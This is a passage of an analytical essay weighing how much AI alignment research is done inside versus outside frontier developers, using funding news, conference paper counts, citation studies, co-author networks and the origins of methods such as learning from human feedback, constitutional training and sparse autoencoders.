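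OpenAI gave the UK's AI alignment project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic backed the project from the start and, with Amazon's cloud business, supplied computing power. The researchers all work outside the developers, but a count by funding source would class some of their research as inside.

In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains why it funds outside research. It says developers are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but in many kinds of useful inquiry "labs do not retain a comparative advantage." OpenAI also wants outsiders to explore ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It says its money didn't influence the choice of projects.

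The fund's future is uncertain. In February AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI has since said in a notice that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice doesn't explain the change.

### A government team becomes a nonprofit

In June 2026 Irving and other members of AISI's alignment team, which had run the fund, left to start a nonprofit called Sequent. They joined with Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Two weeks later they changed Sequent's name to Resolution because a former colleague had just launched another company called Sequent, as Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

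Resolution's launch statement set a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and a first funding goal of $100 million to $150 million. The group wants theoretical reasons to expect that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. It regards most of the developers' methods as reactive, and says they work but give little insight into when they will fail. It also plans to use AI agents heavily, which takes money and engineering that small nonprofits don't have.

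Irving and his cofounders considered joining a developer. That would have solved several problems, including access to the newest models and a view of how developers train them. They gave two reasons for staying out:

- If they find only evidence that alignment is hard, it is easier to say so loudly from outside. "We might need to yell," as they put it.
- They think that safety research at developers has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that people who join to try something else get drawn into urgent work on current models.

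Resolution was recruiting and raising money when it wrote this, so it had an incentive to stress the difference. The second reason is still plausible, because Superalignment lost out when chips were scarce despite having the largest public commitment any developer had made to long-term alignment research. But Resolution has a similar problem, since it expects that developers may refuse to share their best models with outside groups that lack strong security, and that some may need someone else's permission to share them.

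Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The two organizations agreed on the grant within six weeks of their first conversation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had launched CHAI with $5.6 million ten years earlier. The unconditional $108 million is about 19 times that amount, before adjusting for inflation.

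A team that moves from a government institute to a nonprofit is still outside the frontier developers, so the share of alignment research done inside them doesn't change. The move does change who funds the team and who can say what in public. UK AISI still had an alignment team in October 2026, when its *Current openings at AI Security Institute* included a job leading part of the team's work.

How much the grant adds to outside research depends on where Resolution finds its staff. It wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train beginners. It admits that experienced researchers are already scarce and that it may be competing for them with other new organisations. If it hires mainly from universities and nonprofits, outside research will become more concentrated and better equipped, but not much larger. Hiring from developers would directly raise the share of research done outside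 them. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but it can't match the equity that developers offer.

Resolution predicts more philanthropic money soon, from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Outside research would then depend on the developers' commercial success for funding as well as models.

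## The view that most alignment research is done outside developers

Most published AI safety papers have no author at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is the main evidence that outside researchers do most alignment research. The pattern holds for conference papers, the much larger literature of journal articles and preprints, and public safety datasets. At the leading conferences, about nine in ten safety papers have no detected developer author, so small errors in sorting the papers couldn't reverse the result.

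### Safety papers at three conferences

The most detailed count dates from 2026 and covers papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted all 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. One class was AI safety, meaning research on misalignment and on the most advanced models. The others were ethics and fairness, general capabilities, and a joint class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and rated, on a seven-point scale, how central safety was to the paper.

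| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| Total | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The count was made too early to include NeurIPS 2026, but the other two conferences accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three did from 2019 to 2024. Three quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 and 2026, so any split between developers and everyone else based on this collection mostly describes those two years.

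Silva (2026) found almost the same growth in a separate count, *Whose Safety?*, which used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Over those six years, they made up 3.1% of the papers Silva sorted, compared with 3.2% at the three machine learning conferences.

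The agreement suggests that the papers were sorted reliably, but it is weaker evidence about where the field's boundary should lie. As Silva points out, the language models sort papers using a definition of safety that researchers give them. Silva's definition covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and puts the reliability of ordinary systems in a separate class. The three-conference count used a similar definition, so we would expect similar totals.

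### How many have a developer author

The 2026 count also used the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers to trace the organisations behind them. A program searched each paper's opening page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's employer, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

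When each paper is credited only to its lead organisation, the fellowship programme MATS has the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The developers' counts are higher when they include every paper with at least one author from the organisation: Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

The lead ranking is somewhat unfair to companies. A company counted as the leader only if its authors led the paper, so Google DeepMind got no credit for having one employee among university authors. The rule was looser for other organisations. Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, and a fellowship programme could get credit based on the acknowledgements alone.

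Counting papers by any affiliation avoids this problem and gives an upper limit on the developers' share. The three developers' totals add up to 232 papers (107 + 74 + 51), which counts a paper twice if it has authors at both OpenAI and Anthropic, for example. At most about 10% of the 2,300 papers therefore have a detected author from any of the three.

The people who built the search estimate that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for that raises the upper bound, under full counting, to 258 papers, or 11%.

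Counting only the papers each developer led gives a lower maximum share. Google DeepMind ranked third with 42 papers, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't have led more than 42 each. Together, the three led at most 126 papers, or about 5.5%.

The count gives less detail about where the other papers came from. Only about 600 of the 2,300 had a confirmed link to anything on the list. The remaining roughly 1,700 came from university departments, companies not on the list, and anyone else without a tracked employer or funder. These papers came from outside the three frontier developers, but other large AI companies may have produced some of them.

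### Why the safety organisations' share fell

The share of safety papers with a link to a tracked organisation or funder fell from 56% (five of nine) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes 45 of that year's 999 safety papers, all from ICML, because their titles had changed too much for the search to retrieve them.

This doesn't mean that the developers' share fell, because the list also includes nonprofits, academic institutes, fellowship programmes and the foundations that pay for outside research. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, more than the 107 with a Google DeepMind author. A Berkeley student's paper counts as linked if the student has an Open Philanthropy grant, but not if the student does similar work on a university stipend.

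The developers' share could even have risen. If they wrote none of the five linked papers in 2019 and 60 of the 150 in 2026, their share of all safety papers would have risen from zero to 6% while the linked share fell by 40 percentage points. There were also only nine papers in 2019, so a single paper changes any share for that year by 11 points.

Linked papers increased from five to 150, while papers with no detected link increased from four to 804. About 85% of the increase therefore came from people without a visible tie to the field's own organisations. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), an essay by a doctoral student, had argued that this might happen because ordinary academic incentives, such as prestige and the habit of following well-known researchers, would draw more academics into safety until they outnumbered the dedicated groups.

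### The wider literature

Conference papers are a small part of what researchers publish. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 from 2017 to 2022. The country shares in ETO's newest figures imply a total of around 56,000 from 2019 to 2024.

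Which organisation ranks first depends on the edition and on whether the list covers all articles or only the most-cited tenth in each year.

| Years covered | All safety articles | Most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | American universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the leaders | Google first, then Stanford and MIT |
| 2018–2023 | Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford lead | Carnegie Mellon first |
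| 2019–2024 | Carnegie Mellon first, Google seventh | Tsinghua first, Carnegie Mellon second, Google third |

One year of research can't explain Google's drop from first to seventh, since the last two editions share five of their six years. Changes in ETO's data are a more likely cause. The newest edition records authors' employers more accurately, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

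The figures for the United States support the same conclusion. Its share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions. The number of American articles fell from roughly 13,500 in the second edition to 11,829 in the third, although the third replaced 2018 with 2024, a year with far more research. I wouldn't read anything into changes in Google's rank between editions.

An organisation can also top such a list with a tiny share of the field. In the newest figures, Google has 363 safety articles, about 0.6% of the total. Baidu is the tenth most active company with 76, and OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the top ten, so each has at most 76. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have at most 515 articles, or 0.9%.

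Missing affiliations lower that figure somewhat, because an article without one counts towards the field's total but not towards any organisation, according to ETO's *Documentation*. If half of all articles lacked an affiliation, the ceiling would still be under 2%. Google's share is higher among the most-cited articles, but still only about 2% (119 of about 5,500).

The ETO figures are nevertheless weaker evidence about alignment than the conference count, because ETO defines AI safety broadly. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is one of ETO's ten most active companies in AI safety, with 93 articles. ETO includes research on whether any kind of AI system works reliably on noisy or unfamiliar data, which matters to a company that makes car sensors. A share of under 1% in that field mainly reflects how much AI reliability research is done in places that have nothing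 to do with language models.

Outside researchers also lead in a comparison that favours the companies by including only six universities. Using fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues credit those six, all American, with 438 safety papers and five companies with 255.

### Public safety datasets up to 2024

A safety dataset is a set of questions or conversations used to test a language model or train it to behave better. Researchers might use one to check whether a model gives dangerous advice or agrees with users who are wrong. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. They began with 44 they knew, added 51 other researchers suggested, and found 49 more by following references.

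- For 69 datasets (47.9%), every author worked at a university or nonprofit.
- For 45 (31.3%), the authors came from both industry and academia.
- For 30 (20.8%), every author worked in industry.

Industry's share is therefore 21%, or 52% if mixed teams count. However, most of that industry work comes from companies other than the frontier developers. Meta took part in 13 datasets, Anthropic in nine, Microsoft in seven, Google in six and Alibaba in four. OpenAI isn't among the top five companies, so it took part in at most four. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together took part in at most 19 datasets, or 13%. Including Meta and Microsoft, the share is at most 27%. Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, each took part in 15 datasets.

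This record is now dated, because it stops two years before the end of the period and the field has grown quickly since. Of its 144 datasets, 112 were only for evaluation, a kind of work that suits outsiders. Companies' contributions still mattered at particular moments. Röttger and colleagues credit industry with introducing datasets that cover many kinds of harm at once in 2022, including two from Anthropic.

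### Research that conferences miss

A count of papers at three conferences misses research that developers and outside researchers release only as blog posts, reports or preprints. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, publish papers and monthly updates on their own website, Transformer Circuits. Independent researchers and small nonprofits post on the Alignment Forum, an online discussion site, and may never submit their work to a conference or journal.

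The topics in the conference count show how selective acceptance is. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, the subject Redwood Research is known for. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The shortage of AI control papers means the count understates a nonprofit's work at least as much as a developer's.

Other conferences also publish safety research. Of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 68 appeared at computational linguistics conferences and 33 at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. Another 28 existed only as preprints and four only as blog posts.

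Adding the missing work would raise the developers' share only if they wrote more than about 10% of it. That may well be true of technical reports and company blogs, and it is less likely for the Alignment Forum. But it would take a large amount of missing work to change the conclusion. Even if developers took part in all 232 papers and outside researchers published nothing beyond the conferences, developers would need more than 1,800 additional papers to reach half of the total. If outside researchers instead wrote 40% of the missing papers, developers would need about 5,500.

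A stronger objection is that developers do some alignment research they never publish. In one sign of such work, Röttger and colleagues found that, of 16 leading language model releases that reported safety test results, 11 used undisclosed proprietary data. Counting unpublished work would raise the developers' share, but published papers can't show by how much.

### A narrower definition

Even the three-conference count includes safety topics that are not clearly alignment, such as safeguards against misuse and attacks that make a model break its rules. If developers concentrate on alignment, a count of all safety papers understates their share of alignment research.

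If only papers in the narrower field are counted, the developers' share is at most 16.5%. That field has 1,406 papers, including 657 on interpretability, 457 on alignment training and 164 on scalable oversight. The rest cover monitoring, scheming and deception, agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems), control and model organisms. The share would reach 16.5% only if all 232 developer papers were in the narrower field.

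Leaving out interpretability, on the ground that much of it isn't aimed at alignment, would raise the upper limit on developers' share to 31%. But this assumes that developers published nothing on interpretability, red-teaming or safeguards at these conferences, which is certainly false. A narrower definition probably raises the developers' share but still leaves them with a minority of published papers.

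A broader definition lowers the developers' share. The extreme case is ETO's broad field, where the three developers have under 1% of articles, though the share is lower partly because ETO counts journals and preprints as well as conferences.

### Papers of unequal value

Many safety papers may contribute little to solving the alignment problem. One newcomer to the field had a language model summarise almost 4,000 of them and concluded that most weren't substantive and that their authors were mainly building academic careers. This is one person's impression, based partly on summaries, but many people in the dedicated groups have long held a similar view of academic safety research.

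*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* tried to allow for this. It estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and asked how much of their work helped with the long-term safety of very capable systems. Let *C* be the share of their work on making AI more capable and *S* the share on short-term safety. Let *CS* be the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and *SL* the share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. The relevant share of academic work is then

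*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*

With invented values of 80% for *C*, 5% for *S*, 10% for *CS* and 20% for *SL*, the formula gives 1.6% + 1% = 2.6%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 2,340 people. The essay then treated such work as 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the total to 468. By comparison, it counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, of whom 37 worked on safety full time.

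The result depends on guesses, as the essay acknowledges, and the most important is the discount. A critic replied that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve its core problems. The critic guessed that dedicated groups did about 70% of the work when weighted by value. The essay's own examples partly support the critic. It listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, but judged two pieces of work by dedicated groups in 2019 to be more significant.

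Even the critic's figure doesn't imply that developers did most of the valuable work. The dedicated groups included safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and independent researchers. A third of their work took place at universities, by the essay's guess. If that third was of average value, developers could have produced at most about 47% of all the valuable work, and only if MIRI and the independent researchers had contributed nothing.

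Of the recent conference papers, 232 have a developer author and 2,068 do not. The two groups would be equal if each paper with a developer author counted about 8.9 times as much as each of the others. If papers are attributed by lead instead, developers led at most 126, and each of those would have to count at least 17 times as much. Those are high thresholds for typical papers, but a few very influential ones could raise the average that far, and developers' safety papers do collect many more citations than most.

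## The view that developers produce the research that counts most

Those who think developers do most of the important alignment research judge it by influence instead of the number of papers. By that measure, developers could write a tenth of the papers and still do most of the research that matters. People who hold this view point to developers' lead in citations and to the standard methods for making a language model helpful and harmless, which became famous through developers' papers.

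The main evidence comes from Strauss and colleagues. Their AI Disclosures Project summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), concludes that companies now "set the agenda" for AI research.

### Citations at eleven institutions

Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 safety papers dated January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. A language model put each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment or ethics and bias.

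The table uses fractional counting and gives the results for all generative AI papers, including those on safety.

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
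| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| MIT | 607 | 12,276 | 20 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

For safety papers alone, Anthropic and OpenAI have the most citations, followed by Google DeepMind. The companies' lead over the universities comes mainly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation. The lead mostly disappears when measured by number of papers, with only Google DeepMind ahead of every university. Safety papers make up about 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% at the universities.

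### The chance of writing a top paper

Companies might collect more citations simply because they work on popular topics. To check this, Strauss and colleagues estimated the probability *p* that a paper is among the most-cited 1%, using a logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + topic + institution type + (topic × institution type)

The topic term records whether a paper is about safety and, if so, which of the eight categories it belongs to. The institution term records whether it comes from a company or a university, and the last term lets the companies' advantage vary by topic. After allowing for topic, the probability rises from below 1–2% for university papers to around 9% for company papers. The study reports this as 4.5 times the odds, but 4.5 is the ratio of the probabilities, taking 2% for university papers. The ratio of the odds is about 4.8, or nearly 10 if the university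 figure is 1%.

The 9% can't be an average for all company papers. The five companies had at least 2,157 papers before the adjustment for authorship, and 9% of those would be 194, but the top 1% of 9,439 papers is only about 94. The figure must apply to the topics where companies do best.

The regression also doesn't control for a paper's age or how well known its authors were. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this for AI research in general. Over 25 years of publications, teams made up only of company researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers, even after controlling for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, so hiring senior people from prestigious places doesn't fully explain the companies' lead.

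### Fewer papers in 2024

These institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind might be holding back research for competitive reasons. They add that the company had changed from a pure research laboratory into the home of a product, Gemini.

However, output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such product to protect. A real fall in generative AI research at these universities would be surprising, because over the same year the three largest machine learning conferences accepted 35% more papers, and the number of safety papers they accepted more than tripled. Part of the drop may come from gaps in the publication index, so the drop is weak evidence that developers became more secretive.

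### What eleven institutions can't show

The companies' 383 papers are a third of the 1,178 in the sample, but this isn't their share of the field, because the sample leaves out nonprofits, government institutes, start-ups and every university except six. Redwood Research and Mila, for example, aren't in it.

The comparison of citations has a similar limit, because each developer can have more citations than any one university even when universities together have more than the developers. In the table, the three frontier developers have 95,289 citations and the six universities have 78,858. Adding three more universities, each with as many citations as New York University, would put the universities ahead.

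Adding OpenAI's missing paper on human feedback, which has roughly 13,000 citations, would strengthen the developers' case, and it would then take five such universities to overtake them. But that one paper has about as many citations as all 433 of the University of Washington's papers combined, and it would raise OpenAI's total by 73%.

Most of the conference safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, so the citation comparison mostly describes an earlier, much smaller field, in which a few developers' papers had less competition.

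In the table, papers from the three developers average 87 citations, about four times the universities' average of 22. A rough way to weight the conference safety papers by citations is to count each of the 232 with a developer author four times and each of the others once. That would raise the developers' share from 10% to 31%.

The right ratio may be higher, because the average outside paper probably has fewer citations than papers from these leading universities, and Google's many papers on other subjects pull down the developers' average. At a ratio of eight, the developers' share would be 47%, so research inside and outside developers could be roughly equal when weighted by citations. That share is much larger than their tenth of the papers, but it doesn't show that they do most of the research that counts.

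### What citations reward

Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides building on them. Anyone who writes about ChatGPT has reason to cite OpenAI's papers on training such models, even in a paper about education or medicine. Strauss and colleagues note that applied alignment research helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to prominence. The products then make the research better known, so some citations reflect commercial success.

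The citation habits of company-funded researchers may add to the effect. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias*, a 2025 study of funding acknowledgements and citations, found that company-funded papers are cited more, tend to cite other company-funded papers, and favour new work over old. The last two habits would raise developers' citation counts, and favouring new work would also obscure the older university research that a method builds on.

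Citations are therefore a poor guide to where a method came from, and tracing methods back to their first papers is a better test. Three suitable cases are learning from human feedback and constitutional training, which are ways of training a model, and sparse autoencoders, which are a tool for examining its internal workings.

### Learning from human feedback

Many tasks are easy to judge but hard to specify. A person can recognise a good backflip but would struggle to write a formula that rewards one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks on such judgements instead:

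1. An agent, such as a simulated robot, tries to do a task.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer.
4. The agent trains to get high predicted scores, while people compare more clips.

The predictor assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. The probability is 50% if the totals are equal and 73% if clip 1's total is one point higher. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952.

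"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" showed that about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five of its six authors worked at AI developers, three at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The sixth, Tom Brown, listed no employer.

Learning from human ratings or rankings was an older idea. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on it, the earliest from 2011. They write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. Akrour's group worked in French public research and Wilson's at Oregon State University. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, also describes the 2017 method as an extension of earlier preference-based learning.

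The developers added scale. Akrour's systems had at most four degrees of freedom, and people had to choose by hand which features of the behaviour mattered. The method in the 2017 paper worked on Atari games and on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, without hand-chosen features. Besides using more computing power, the researchers showed people short clips instead of whole attempts, which yielded about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time.

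OpenAI later applied the method to language models, first for summarising text and then for following instructions in general. The paper with 13,000 citations is from this last stage, and all of its authors worked at OpenAI. If credit is measured by citations, most of it goes to the last stage of work that began in universities and public institutes.

### Constitutional training

Human feedback is expensive. Companies typically collect tens of thousands of judgements, and nobody can easily tell from them what a model has learned to value. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, called the constitution.

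In the first stage of training, a model answers requests designed to draw out harmful responses, then criticises each answer according to one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers train the original model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to each request, and a model chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which guides further training in the same way as human feedback.

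The researchers used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from humans. Human raters found the resulting model significantly less harmful than models trained on human feedback, and it almost never evaded a question. When overtrained, it lectured users or added stock reassurances.

The paper lists all 51 authors under Anthropic. One of them, Sam Bowman, also led a research group at New York University at the time, so a rule that split each author's credit among their employers would give the university a small share.

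The method's precursors came from a wider mix of institutions than the paper's authors did. Bai and colleagues describe the method as an extension of learning from human feedback, which already drew on outside work. They call three earlier methods that used self-criticism or natural-language feedback "very similar" to their first stage. One of those came from OpenAI and the other two mainly from universities and nonprofits. They also see a similarity to the rules that DeepMind had used to train its Sparrow chatbot. The second stage, in which a model's judgements replace people's, looks like the larger advance, and it came from a developer.

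### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to work out what the model is doing. One possible explanation is superposition, where a model represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature, such as "legal language" or "the letter W".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo this. It takes the list of neuron activations *x* and turns it into a longer list of feature strengths *c*, then uses *c* to produce a reconstruction *x̂* of the original. Training minimises

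‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and *α* sets the size of this penalty. Researchers hope that each of the few features left for any piece of text stands for one recognisable thing.

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders came from outside the developers. In 1997 Olshausen and Field described the problem of expressing data as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, published in 2025, traces early sparse autoencoders to work on images by Coates and Ng in 2011 and by Makhzani and Frey in 2014. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning, a related technique, to a language model.

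Anthropic took the next step in 2022 by studying superposition in very small networks. The start-up Conjecture took up the idea in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It created artificial data with known features and found that a simple sparse autoencoder could recover them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to real, though small, language models. The affiliations listed on the paper are EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research, none of which is a frontier developer. One author, Lee Sharkey, had also worked on the Conjecture report.

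Cunningham and colleagues scored the features with a procedure from OpenAI, in which a language model writes a description of a feature and the score measures how well that description predicts when the feature is active. Sparse features scored much better in the model's early layers than individual neurons or the output of older statistical methods, but hardly better in the last layer. In a second test, they changed the model's answer to a simple grammatical task by editing a small number of features, and needed fewer edits than with the standard statistical alternative.

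Anthropic, which had been working on the method independently, published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 5 October 2023, the month after the outside paper. It studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, using 8 billion sets of activations, compared with about 7 million in the outside group's editing test. Researchers still use the method. In March 2026, for example, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* described it as a scalable way to break a model's activations into features.

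This case is the hardest to reconcile with the view that developers produce the research that counts most. Anthropic made superposition a prominent question and later ran the larger experiment, but outside researchers were the first to publish results on real language models. Without Anthropic's October paper, the field would still have had the method, though probably with less data and less attention.

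### Did universities supply the ideas?

The usual reply to the citation figures is that universities supply the concepts and companies scale them up. Strauss and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and the AI Disclosures Project adds that the study doesn't separate fundamental from applied research. Liang and colleagues offer some general support, finding that teams made up only of academics produced more novel papers, while company teams were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models.

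Learning from human feedback fits this reply well, since the 2017 paper presents scaling up as its main contribution. Constitutional training fits less well. It drew on some outside work on self-criticism, but it was based most closely on a method that developers had already adopted and scaled up. Sparse autoencoders had academic origins, but a start-up and a group of nonprofit and independent researchers, not a university department, adapted them to language models. The footnote also lists the Transformer among the areas where academia provides the concepts, which is doubtful because Google introduced it.

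Calling the developers' part "scaling up" can also make it sound easier than it was. Preference learning existed for years before 2017, but nobody had used it to train anything as complex as an Atari player, and a method that works only on toy problems does little to make real systems safer. The developers contributed a lot to the two training methods, even where the first idea wasn't theirs. Outside researchers would have found it much harder to test constitutional training in 2022, because the experiments needed a 52-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well and large collections of harmful requests.

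Three famous methods are a small sample, and two of them are famous because developers used them in products. Developers decide which methods go into their models, so a good outside idea that no developer adopts would not appear in a comparison like this one.

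## Research that crosses the boundary, and who gets the credit

Learning from human feedback and sparse autoencoders both passed between developers and outside researchers before they were widely used. People and money also move in both directions. This supports a third view of the split, that inside and outside research are so entangled that any single percentage is misleading. That view fits fellowship papers well but is less convincing for the whole field, because most recent safety papers have no visible tie to a developer.

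### A network of co-authors

The main evidence that research inside and outside frontier AI developers is entangled comes from *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science doctoral students at Columbia University. They collected 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and built one network of authors and one of institutions.

In the author network, a paper with *n* authors links every pair of them with a strength of 1/√(*n* − 1). A two-author paper gives its pair a link of 1, while a 51-author paper gives each pair a link of 0.14. This is meant to stop papers with long author lists from dominating the network, but it only partly works, because each of the 51 authors has 50 such links, which add up to about 7. The study names its weighting after the network scientist Mark Newman, but he divided by *n* − 1 instead, which gives every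 author a total of 1 per paper.

In the institution network, a paper links two institutions with a strength of ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the number of authors from each. Five authors from each institution give a strength of 3.3, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.3. A paper written entirely inside one company adds no link.

The study uses two measures of how central someone is. Betweenness centrality is high for a person who often lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two other people. Eigenvector centrality is high for an institution with strong links to other well-connected institutions. The main findings are:

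- Over 95% of authors belong to one connected network, and so do 95.6% of institutions.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers of any institutions, but elite universities rank far above them in eigenvector centrality.
- Authors with more than one affiliation across their papers are under 10% of the network, but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed employers in mid-career.
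- Institutions work with other types of institution almost as readily as with their own. The study's measure of this preference is 0.087, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that they work only with their own type.

The students conclude that AI safety is a "trading zone", in which institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent.

The method partly produces the finding about affiliations. An author with only one paper can't connect other people, because their co-authors are all directly linked to one another already. Such an author also has little chance to show a second affiliation. Most of the 1,815 authors are probably in this position. Fewer than 182 have several affiliations, so if they make up 60% of the top group, that group has at most about 300 members. A true top quarter would have about 450, so a great many authors must be tied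 at the bottom. Comparing only authors with at least two papers would be fairer.

Changing employers also doesn't always mean crossing the boundary. Someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic has two affiliations, both with frontier developers.

The developers' low centrality doesn't fit the third view well. If they write many of the field's best-known papers largely on their own, those papers are easy to classify as inside research. But the measure may exaggerate how insular developers are, because one paper by authors from 20 universities adds 190 links among universities.

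Readers of the study objected that 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that adding the publication lists of similar programmes and nonprofits would bring the total to 400 or 500. This reader suspected that universities looked central partly because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another reader objected that the students had chosen papers that a few reading lists and online communities treat as the canon.

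The students replied that they had meant to capture the canon, and had avoided keywords because these might distort the picture of a field that spans so many disciplines. They agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check, and planned to make one. They also accepted that the universities' position might be an artefact of fellows listing their graduate programmes as their affiliation.

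### How fellowship papers get their affiliations

A typical fellow is paid by a nonprofit, supervised by a developer's employee and still enrolled at a university. MATS pays each fellow in its winter 2027 group $1,250 a week for 12 weeks, plus $2,000 a week for computing, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). That comes to $39,000 per fellow, including $24,000 for computing.

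If a MATS fellow lists a university, a count by affiliation credits the university with research it may not have funded or supervised. The mentor's employer gets credit only if the mentor is an author and lists that employer. MATS may appear only in a footnote or the acknowledgements.

Crediting the programme, as the 2026 conference count did, can correct for this but can also overcorrect. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents and their safety features, acknowledges MATS for paying stipends to two of its nine authors, one of whom led the project. Crediting the whole paper to MATS would ignore the institutions of the other seven.

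Anthropic funds the Anthropic Fellows programme, so listing the programme separately from Anthropic counts its research as outside work. But the programme is small, accepting about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or roughly 30 people.

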